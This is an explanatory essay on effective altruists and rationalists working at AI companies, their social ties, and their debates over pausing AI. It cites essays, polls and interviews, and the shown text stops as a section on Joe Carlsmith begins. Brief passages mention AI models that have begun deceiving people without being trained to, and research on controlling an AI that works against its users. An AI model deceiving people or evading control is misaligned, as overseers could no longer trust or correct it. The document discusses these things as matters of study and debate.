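# Loyalty and dissent over AI risk in the effective altruism and rationalist communities

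## Who are the effective altruists and rationalists, and how did they come to work at AI companies?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, through careers as well as donations. The rationalist community grew around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking and the danger of advanced AI. In the San Francisco Bay Area the two overlap so heavily that people often speak of "the community", meaning the effective altruists and rationalists who work on AI risk or worry about it. They worried about it when most academics considered the subject fringe. Many of them now work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the other companies that train the most capable AI models. Others in the same circles think nobody should be building such models yet, and some of them criticize their own friends for doing so.

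### Origins and institutions

The rationalist community is the older of the two. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, to prepare for a "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. LessWrong, a website for his essays on reasoning, followed in 2009. He also wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings, including the fan fiction, with their decision to enter the field.

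Effective altruism came out of finance and moral philosophy. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, who had both worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill led the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, and the website 80,000 Hours, named for the rough length of a working life, began to advise graduates on which careers would do the most good. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes the typical member as young, male, white, highly educated and left of centre. This description relies on a 2019 survey, so it may be out of date.

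Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist, who set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Its partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a staff member's post on the EA Forum, lists some of what one team there has funded: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, university groups, a Berkeley research centre called Constellation, and MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors.

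Effective altruists and rationalists argue mostly on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays them. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more than newcomers' votes. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so a comment can have high karma even if most voters disagree with it. Karma is therefore a fair guide to what regular users want others to read, but a poor measure of how many people agree with it.

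### Why AI risk became a leading cause

Effective altruists rank causes by how large a problem is, how far extra effort could reduce it and how few people already work on it. In the early years this favoured malaria nets and deworming pills, which had been tested in trials that made it possible to estimate the cost of saving a life. AI risk had no comparable evidence, but it rose in the ranking on the basis of expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth as much as saving 8,000 people for certain. Longtermism, the view that the welfare of future people should weigh heavily in present decisions, makes preventing extinction much more valuable still, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

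Karnofsky is an example of a sceptical funder who was persuaded. In 2011, as Taillandier and colleagues recount, he declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. He shared many of its most controversial views, but he saw few people with relevant knowledge endorsing its ability to act on them. By 2015 he had changed his mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines smarter than people might escape control, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had drawn attention to AI risk. Karnofsky now concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff, so he no longer held the lack of outside endorsement against MIRI.

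The inquiry behind this reversal was thin. It consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public. These conversations were a good way to learn about their worries, but a poor way to check whether they were right. Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation could reliably predict breakthroughs. They knew they were making a bet with a large possible payoff.

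Many members did not follow. One interviewee in the same study kept giving to malaria charities and called longtermist estimates "kind of like magic numbers". A researcher at Open Philanthropy described a disconnect between leaders who had shifted their focus towards existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and the rest of the movement.

### From worry to employment

The way effective altruists had learned to think about jobs partly explains why people who feared AI went to work for the companies developing it. Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her critical book *Empire of AI* (2025), retells a 2013 calculation by MacAskill, who compared a graduate who gets rich and donates with one who works for a charity. He assumed that the donor pays for two charity workers, each at an organisation ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half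 of the good the graduate would have done there would have happened anyway. Two times ten, doubled, makes the donor forty times as useful. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary, and they are, but the way of thinking matters more than the number. It holds that a morally ambiguous job can be better than a blameless one if its effects are large enough, and that part of what anyone does in a job would get done without them.

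DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought, was an early destination. In the early 2010s it gave researchers who cared about alignment (making AI systems act according to human values) more resources and research time than a university could. OpenAI opened in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely.

The fullest early statement of why the community should get close to AI developers is Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which explains a grant of $30 million over three years. The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It argued, roughly, that a handful of organisations were trying to build transformative AI and employed the best researchers, so safety work would need to be based inside them and would gain legitimacy from being there.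 If the technology arrived within 20 years or so, OpenAI would have far more influence over events than any group that worked on risk alone. Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted this description. It would judge whether to renew the grant by whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI to become one.

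Insiders, the members who work at an AI company or seek influence through access to one, hold this theory. It spread well beyond the boardroom. Hao reports that online EA and AI safety forums urged members to join the leading companies, especially those that seemed to need more watchdogs, and 80,000 Hours listed openings at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board.

### The house on Delano Avenue

People on the two sides of the OpenAI grant knew each other through a shared house. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at Google, lived in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with his sister Daniela, who worked at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé, Karnofsky. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders and a friend of Daniela's from Stripe, often visited. He had already tried and failed to recruit Dario and another housemate for OpenAI's founding team. This account comes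 from a 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima.

Early that year, Brockman argued in the house that the makers of such a technology had a duty to warn the whole American public about what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the most bullish forecasts, and Dario preferred to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they did not want the public to know, and he later saw the exchange as showing a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Hagey and Jin relied on interviews with employees and people close to the leaders a decade later, after a bitter falling-out, so the disagreement may be remembered as sharper than it was.

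Dario joined OpenAI in mid-2016. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant the following March, it disclosed that Dario and Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, both advised it on technical matters and lived with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela. She later joined OpenAI too, so for a time Karnofsky sat on the board of an organisation that employed his wife and his brother-in-law. Open Philanthropy counted the "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier. It gave only its official reasons for the grant, which could have persuaded a funder with no personal ties to OpenAI, so it is impossible to tell from the announcement whether the relationships also made the grant more likely.

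Dario rose to lead research at OpenAI, where his team launched the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Towards the end of 2020 a group formed around him to leave, and Daniela led the exit negotiations. The siblings announced Anthropic in 2021. Hao traces the split to a dispute over how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation, and to distrust of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over a deal with Microsoft. Hagey and Jin accept that safety was a motive but also describe years of fighting over credit, promotions and who could work on which project. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because a person who expects AI to be dangerous has reason to care who holds power over it. Dario's demand to report directly to the board and his refusal to work with Brockman were both about power.

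In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into "market" companies, which do good by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which study the technology's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Nearly a dozen colleagues left with the Amodeis. The community now had a company, Anthropic, whose founders came from its own social circles. Many newcomers to AI safety joined Anthropic, while others filled the vacancies at OpenAI. Some former allies have since turned against Anthropic.

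### A small world

The Delano Avenue house was unusually influential, but shared houses are an ordinary part of EA life, as are annual conferences and informal meetups, according to Taillandier and colleagues. Steve Hsu, host of the podcast Manifold, recorded an episode at FAR Labs, a Berkeley office that he had heard could hold 120 AI safety researchers at a time. Transformer's article on insularity doubts that one could find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at an AI company. Its example is Christiano, who left OpenAI and founded a research group from which the model-testing organisation METR emerged. He went on to a senior safety post in the US government, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, which the article discloses is Transformer's main funder.

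Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying this community in 2022. For *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), they examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions to learn how the community develops and sustains itself. They concluded that once-separate circles had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. In their account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. They describe a hypothetical student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on those forums.

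Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, summarises the study as describing close networks, private jargon, reliance on trust, and insularity. Other sources give examples of each. Members ask for each other's "timelines" (how soon they expect powerful AI) and "p(doom)" (how likely they think catastrophe is). To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main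 claim, though such a small sample, coded by one person, supports only a rough estimate.

Ahmed and her colleagues are not neutral observers. Their paper appeared in a special issue whose editors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, see the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists as a constraint on what computer scientists can say. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed called the community's fears speculative and its institutions a source of hype, though she also said that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest. Her team began its search for AI safety workers with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. A search that starts from one movement's grants will tend to find people connected through that movement. The paper's description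 of the forums and career sites is reliable, since anyone can visit them, but it doesn't show whether the community's fears are justified, because a close network with its own journals and slang would look much the same if its warnings were correct.

### Who counts as a member

The effective altruism and rationalist communities are less unified than the word "community" suggests. They have no membership roll, and some people who attend the events and wear the T-shirts decline the EA label. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) and found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might suppose. The sample is small, but one would expect agreement to be greatest among specialists inside the field.

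The communities are most deeply divided over the AI companies. The insiders' opponents are the advocates, current or former members who campaign publicly to stop or slow AI development. PauseAI calls for a pause, meaning an enforced international halt to training more capable models. Holly Elmore, who had been an effective altruist organiser and researcher before she began organising protests, founded its American branch, PauseAI US. Stop AI, a separate Bay Area group, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

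## Why did the community long avoid opposing AI companies, and what changed?

Before 2023, few people in the community campaigned against the AI companies. Many members tried not to speed AI up, but most dismissed the idea of slowing it down or never considered it. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with both effective altruists and rationalists, wrote in August 2022 that readers of his AI safety posts most often asked why people who thought AI might end the world weren't fighting the companies building it.

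### The fossil fuel community

Alexander answered with an analogy in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagined oil companies and environmental activists belonging to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon would do "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace would do "fossil fuel safety". (In AI, "capabilities" means work that makes AI more powerful.) They would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI already worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about AI kept founding and funding new companies.

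Alexander took the case for hostility toward AI companies seriously. He thought members could push for regulation, or at least show some disapproval when a friend went into capabilities research, instead of admiring the project. But he worried about who would benefit. Shaming would most harm the companies most responsive to it, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies like Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Regulation could slow every American company at once, but it wouldn't slow China. Alexander asked his readers to choose between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 and from China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he conceded that a thirty-year delay might be worthwhile no matter who came first.

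In a fight, the community would also lose things it already had. The companies paid for safety teams and let them use the latest models. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and Alexander feared that they would come to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Some companies were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, sometimes said that he might slow down when superintelligence was close. Alexander called the argument for opposing the companies "pretty slim".

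All of this assumes that the friendly companies were safer than the competitors behind them, which Alexander himself doubted. He thought OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, and he expected Anthropic to end up racing too. But he didn't have a better plan. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they told him that someone else was working on it or that it might be a secret.

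### Katja Grace's list of objections

Four months later, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published a long reply, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). It responded to Alexander's reasons and to others she had collected in months of conversations. She first argued that people around her were applying a double standard. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. When that proved too hard, they rejected the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

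Many of the objections she had heard were strategic. People argued that someone more reckless would win the race, and that a delay would only mean dying a few years later. They said nobody could convince AI professors of the danger, let alone the public, and that regulators wouldn't understand what they were regulating. Some thought faster progress was safer, because it would be smoother or because safety research works best on AI that is already nearly dangerous.

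Grace suspected that other motives were social or emotional, and that people were less willing to defend them. Slowing down someone else's project means conflict, which is uncomfortable. The researchers were friends, so campaigning against their work felt like "defecting", the game theory term for betraying a cooperative partner. People who loved technology hated to sound like Luddites. Some hoped that AI would arrive in time to save them from death, and they might die during a delay that hardly mattered to posterity. Working out how to make a mind from mathematics was also extremely interesting. And "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they dropped the idea. Grace agreed with a LessWrong user called lc that there was something close to a taboo on the topic.

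Grace's most technical answer was about the arms race. In a normal arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. In her "suicide race", by contrast, any building destroys everything both players own. In a milder version, this happens half the time, and otherwise the normal arms race continues. The payoffs to one player are as follows.

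| Game | Both build | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Neither builds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arms race | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% risk of destruction | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

In the suicide race, neither player has a reason to build, even if the other does. At 50% risk, each player does best by copying the other, because building yields −6 rather than −10 if the other builds, and refraining yields 0 rather than −1 if the other refrains. Mutual restraint is then stable, as long as each side expects it of the other.

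With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%. Grace says the numbers are made up, and extinction would obviously be a loss of more than ten times the price of the research. Counting extinction as a larger loss lowers the 45% threshold, so fewer people should be willing to start a race. The 90% threshold doesn't move, because in this game a second builder adds no danger once the first has started. Anyone who says "they'll build it anyway, so we should too" relies on something like this assumption, which fits badly with Alexander's own worry that companies in a race would have little time for safety.

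Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, AI without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends everything on speed, and half of one's own safety work carries over to the rival. The best choice in this example is to put everything into safety, even though the inputs seem to favor racing, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a better chance of winning. Other inputs give different answers. Grace concluded only that nobody should assume racing is the sensible choice.

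She answered people who called a slowdown hopeless by listing valuable technologies that the world had held back out of caution, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with quite different cultures had often adopted similar limits without a treaty.

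She argued most sharply about friendship with AI researchers. Many of them thought the technology might kill everyone, so she saw asking for caution as a way of cooperating with them. If cooperation meant that safety people kept quiet while capabilities people built dangerous machines, she didn't see why it should be called cooperation. The companies might well retaliate, but in that case, she wrote, people should say "we might get punished" rather than use the moral language of betrayal. She also asked who "we" were. Even if the community couldn't risk offending its friends at the companies, billions of other people with a stake in the matter had no such friends.

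### Replies from inside the community

Grace's essay reached 339 karma on the EA Forum, a high score given that many readers had supposedly refused to think about its proposal. She could "go either way" on any particular intervention, though her tentative guess was yes. She mainly wanted people to stop ruling out the whole subject.

The better replies on LessWrong dealt with incentives. One reader pointed out that a company decides whether to build a model 1% better than the last one, never whether to build superintelligence, and that each small step usually goes well and makes money. Nobody knows which step will be fatal, so the world can't avoid it the way people avoid eating sand, one of Grace's examples. Another reader doubted that companies which spent almost nothing on safety would agree to stop altogether. He wanted stronger evidence of danger first, because a scientific consensus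 could bring in tens of billions of dollars for safety research and make regulation far easier. A third worry was "overhang", the idea that computing power would keep getting cheaper during a pause and AI might leap forward when the pause ended.

People also argued over whether there had been a taboo at all. Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, said that one or two dozen influential people around LessWrong treated those who worked on AI governance as delusional for hoping governments could coordinate. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed and said that members suggested coordination all the time. A commenter who worked at OpenAI called Critch's charge hyperbolic and unfair. Critch replied that he had been defending people like the commenter, and that dozens of people he had met around LessWrong would consider a job at OpenAI a betrayal of the community.

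This surprised another commenter, whose own circle was AI safety researchers in Berkeley and who would have been "shocked" to hear such a view. Someone else in the thread then expressed a view close to it, that most people who had worked on alignment at OpenAI had probably caused great harm. This person favoured stronger norms against working at AI companies, even in safety roles.

Everyone here was generalising from the people they knew, and each could have been right about those people. Hostility to OpenAI clearly existed by the winter of 2022–23, but it was patchy enough that a safety researcher in Berkeley, where one would most expect to hear it, apparently had not heard it.

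### A shared utopia

Jeffrey Heninger thought that Alexander had missed a simpler explanation for the peace between safety and capabilities researchers: they want the same future. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2023), he argued that both groups believe humanity should aim for a technological utopia, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to give the AI human values.

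Environmentalists and oil companies share no such belief. Some environmentalists want a society that uses less energy, and many more want abundant energy from other sources. Heninger compared AI safety researchers to the smaller group who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner, with safer pipelines or scrubbers for coal smoke. It would not be surprising if a pipeline safety expert later founded a fracking company. He wanted more people to act like the advocates of alternative energy, by pursuing space travel or longer lives directly and rejecting the idea that AGI was inevitable.

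Heninger offered this as an observation, without a survey to support it, but it fits a few facts that strategy alone doesn't explain, such as the personal hope of escaping death that Grace had noticed. He also pointed to *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, a 2022 post by Nate Soares of MIRI and his colleague Rob Bensinger. Even at MIRI, the most pessimistic organisation in the field, people wanted superintelligence eventually. But this shared hope can't be the whole explanation. Both men later backed a halt without having to give up the hope, since a person can want superintelligence very much and still think that nobody should build it for decades.

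### The closing of the Lightcone offices

Habryka had begun to suspect that he was part of the problem. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, and he estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office, including guests and people who came for parties. AI Impacts had its main office there. In January 2023, Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace announced that the Lightcone office would close in late March.

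Habryka said the office had made sense only if the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this for some time, and the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange, had greatly deepened his doubt. He now thought the community was likely enough to be doing harm that he couldn't justify helping it grow. FTX's grant-making fund had supplied about $4 million of the $9.5 million in grants that Lightcone counted as income for 2022, so a shortage of money may have played some part, though neither man gave it as a reason.

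Habryka counted AI development as a large part of the harm, and he had worried about it since before the FTX scandal. In October 2022, a month before the exchange collapsed, he listed 17 gloomy beliefs. He thought people who feared AGI had been responsible for a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it, and that warnings about its power had mostly made others want to build it. He also thought the community should try to delay AI, even if that meant conflict with the companies, but that people found such plans hard to discuss. The following January he added that the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better if none of them existed.

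One item on the list is direct testimony about the taboo. Habryka wrote that several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts and comments, or to threaten their authors with moderation. One subject they objected to was how OpenAI didn't seem to take alignment very seriously. The others had nothing to do with AI companies; one was the use of gene drives against malaria. None of the people who complained had first posted a counterargument. He didn't name them, so nobody else can check his account, but he was the person who would have received such requests.

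Pace's reasons were more ordinary. He thought that running two sites required too much travelling, that an office was hard to change once it was set up, and that the people in it did little to help each other grow. He too disliked the thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and FTX had been among the main beneficiaries of the community's resources. A member of the team later wrote that he had wanted to move on mainly because they could do something greater with their time, while Habryka wanted to separate from the whole ecosystem and ask whether it was improving the world at all. Habryka also wondered whether he was just rationalising an old-timer's dislike of seeing his social scene turn professional.

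Some readers were unconvinced. One asked what the community's influence on OpenAI's founding, seven years earlier, had to do with closing an office now. Another thought alignment was much easier than Habryka believed, and so thought his influence on AI had been good.

### How opposition became speakable

AI risk became a public concern after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Jamie Bernardi, one of the 17 experts Euan McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, credited ChatGPT with pushing AI into the mainstream and setting off a rush of interest among policymakers. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Some 30,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *AI Pause Debate Week*, the introduction to a series of posts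 on the EA Forum. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but didn't mention a pause.

Yudkowsky changed his public stance at about the same time, though his view of what it would take to stop AI hardly changed. According to Habryka, Yudkowsky had long thought that a DeepMind monopoly on AGI would be good and worth protecting. In 2022, in passages that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world a year or so later. He argued that restraint by the big companies would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In March 2023 he publicly called for something close to that in a Time magazine essay, which proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large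 training runs. In 2025 he and Soares made the same demand to a general audience in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The EA Forum held its own debate in September 2023. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised it and invited people on several sides to write. Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, yet they couldn't agree on what "pause" meant, whether it was possible or whether it would help. They came closest to agreeing that a successful pause would require governments to ban models above a certain size, for example any that took more computing power to train than GPT-4.

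Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, supported a pause on large training runs through an agreement among countries and international corporations. Nora Belrose opposed one. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that the world probably couldn't establish a global pause that did what its supporters wanted, and that if it could, the powers needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. She also expected safety research to get worse because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models, and she thought other work would move underground or to places with looser rules. Unlike Alexander's case the year before, hers didn't involve the community's friendships with the companies.

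Holly Elmore wanted the community to appeal to the public. Her post, *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, has 263 karma, the most in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collection. Belrose's post has 141, though karma is a poor measure of agreement. In an interview with McLean, Elmore said she thought people in AI safety preferred technical solutions partly because they enjoyed technical work, and that many hoped to fix things through "elite shady back-room deals" with the companies. She also said the public and governments had more power to do good than effective altruists liked to think.

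People who agreed on nearly everything else disagreed about when to pause AI development. Some argued that if society gets only one chance at a pause, it might be wiser to save it until AI is speeding up AI research, when each month of a pause would matter more. A pause advocate on the EA Forum replied that aiming for the last possible minute was reckless, and that anyone who wanted a pause at any date had to start asking for it now.

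Others worried about how campaigning would change the people who did it. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, also wanted AI to develop more slowly, and he thought members disagreed more about culture than about substance. He hoped AI safety would become the place where the best young researchers came to talk about the models. He feared it would instead come to resemble the wing of environmentalism that opposes nuclear power, with members who felt guilty about paying for ChatGPT. One reader replied that refusing to fund the leading AI company seemed perfectly reasonable. Another asked Ngo to state his conflict of interest, and he added a note about his employer within the hour.

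### Were company policies a substitute for a pause?

In the same month as the debate, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of commitments on which safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more capable models. Supporters saw such a policy as a conditional pause, since the company would have to stop if its models became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. During the debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for conditional pauses of this general kind in a post that has 100 karma.

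In October, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, attacked this kind of moderation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. He accused people who feared extinction of hiding their real views to keep their influence. Two days later Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, published *We're Not Ready*. He said he would have the world pause if it were up to him. Since it wasn't, he thought scaling policies were a good compromise with people who saw less danger. On the EA Forum, Karnofsky's post has 150 karma and Leahy's has −5. Leahy's wish to stop AI can hardly explain the gap, given how well Elmore's post had done a month before. Readers more likely objected to being called liars, or to seeing people they knew called liars.

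Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made the insiders' complaint to McLean. He said Conjecture was doing outreach badly because it argued against sensible proposals, such as scaling policies, for not going far enough.

The two sides were partly talking about different problems. A company that keeps its promise to stop can't make its rivals stop, so Alexander's question of who takes the lead remains. An enforced treaty would settle that question, if anyone could get one. A person could support both the policies and a treaty, as Karnofsky more or less did. The policies would become a substitute for a treaty only if they persuaded politicians that the companies had the risk under control, and in late 2023 neither side could know whether that would happen.

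### How many members want a pause?

The 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* reached no consensus on slowing or pausing AI. Three favoured slowing it down in some way, and one was explicitly against doing so. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. Alex Turner wished AI would develop more slowly but rejected the proposals for a pause, which he saw as a panicked response to baseless theories of the danger.

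They were rather more critical of the companies. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, and three complained that the community was too cosy with them. Daniel Filan made a version of Alexander's comparison, saying that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong. These counts are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every subject with everyone. He also couldn't get an interview with anyone from MIRI, so he probably undercounted support for a halt.

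In the EA Forum poll *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025), 13% of respondents wanted AGI never built, 26% wanted a pause now, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred, 31% preferred other regulation, 5% were neutral and 5% wanted to speed AI up. They placed themselves on a 21-point scale from subsidies for superintelligence to a permanent ban. The poll opened on 9 August 2025 because people at both extremes kept claiming that effective altruists were on the other side.

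Only 39 people voted, so the 13% is five people, the 26% is ten and the 5% is two. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure behind the 13% could be anywhere between about 6% and 27%. Denkenberger's sample wasn't random, and he warned that it might be badly biased. The poll is good evidence that few regular users of the Forum wanted acceleration, but it can't show whether a quarter of the movement or half of it supports an immediate pause.

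The poll also measures how many people hold a view, not how much influence they have. In a discussion of the EA Forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, one commenter concluded "with dismay" that most of the money and power in effective altruism backed a race to build superintelligence "safely". Denkenberger replied with his poll, but conceded that typical Forum users might not represent the money, power or influence.

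Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value. He wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a page of his brief posts, that it united much of the community more strongly than other effective altruist values did. He was describing people who were angry with him, so he may have exaggerated. Still, in 2022 Grace had struggled to get her friends to consider a slowdown at all.

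Members have been slower to oppose working at AI companies. Denkenberger also asked what individuals may do. Depending on how votes that fell between two options are counted, 67% to 74% of the 27 respondents thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role. About half of that group accepted capabilities work, and the other half accepted only safety work. He cautioned that the wording might explain some of the contrast, since the first question was about which policy would be best and the second only about what is permissible.

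## How do members argue over working at an AI company?

Denkenberger's poll showed that some members accept safety jobs at AI companies but not capabilities jobs. Critics such as Remmelt Ellen and Holly Elmore object to the safety jobs too.

### The case for joining

Safety researchers want to work at AI companies because the companies have the best AI. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in August 2024), from the careers guide 80,000 Hours, says researchers there gain stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators. Some bad behaviour also appears only in newer models. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz said that models had gone from hardly deceiving anyone to sometimes doing so, though no company had trained them to. Researchers with access to the newest model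 may spot the next such change first. Labenz's guest Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, added that a safety technique does little good until somebody works through the details of putting it into a product.

One of Transformer's interviewees said that some researchers outside the companies consider their work less relevant if they can't access the models. But how much access matters depends on the project. Todd pointed out that Redwood Research, a small non-profit, helped to pioneer "AI control", the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is working against you.

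In a LessWrong discussion of Ellen's views, one commenter argued that if someone worried about AI risk turns down a job at an AI company, the company will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. He thought this held even for capabilities jobs, because colleagues find a fellow engineer who talks about extinction harder to dismiss than a safety specialist.

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway can excuse almost any job, even a harmful one. 80,000 Hours finds this version of the argument weak. A company that offers you a job probably expects you to do it better than the next candidate, so you may do more harm if the job is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that companies are short of talented people, so an extra applicant means extra work gets done. 80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important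 factor. MacAskill's 2013 calculation had assumed a figure for it.

The remaining argument is that employees who worry about AI risk can influence their own company and its competitors. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, imagined a company in a hurry, with only about ten employees who worry about misalignment and hardly any budget for them. He thought these ten could still cut the risk substantially if they were very thoughtful. The first few precautions tend to be the cheapest and most useful, and researchers elsewhere could prepare work for the ten to use. Companies also copy each other. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both produced similar documents within about a year.

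Shlegeris's argument most strongly supports working at the least careful companies. As someone noted in the discussion of his post, it hardly applies to Anthropic, which already employs many people who would try to use reasonable safety techniques. But if Todd is right, the least careful companies are also where safety-minded employees are least likely to stay. He doubts that many people can stand to work at a company whose mission they reject, and said they tend to quit after a couple of years, as nearly everyone especially concerned about safety at OpenAI had done.

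### Joe Carlsmith goes to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying whether AI might seize power. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave. He explained his reasons for the move at length, along with most of the reasons against it, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025).

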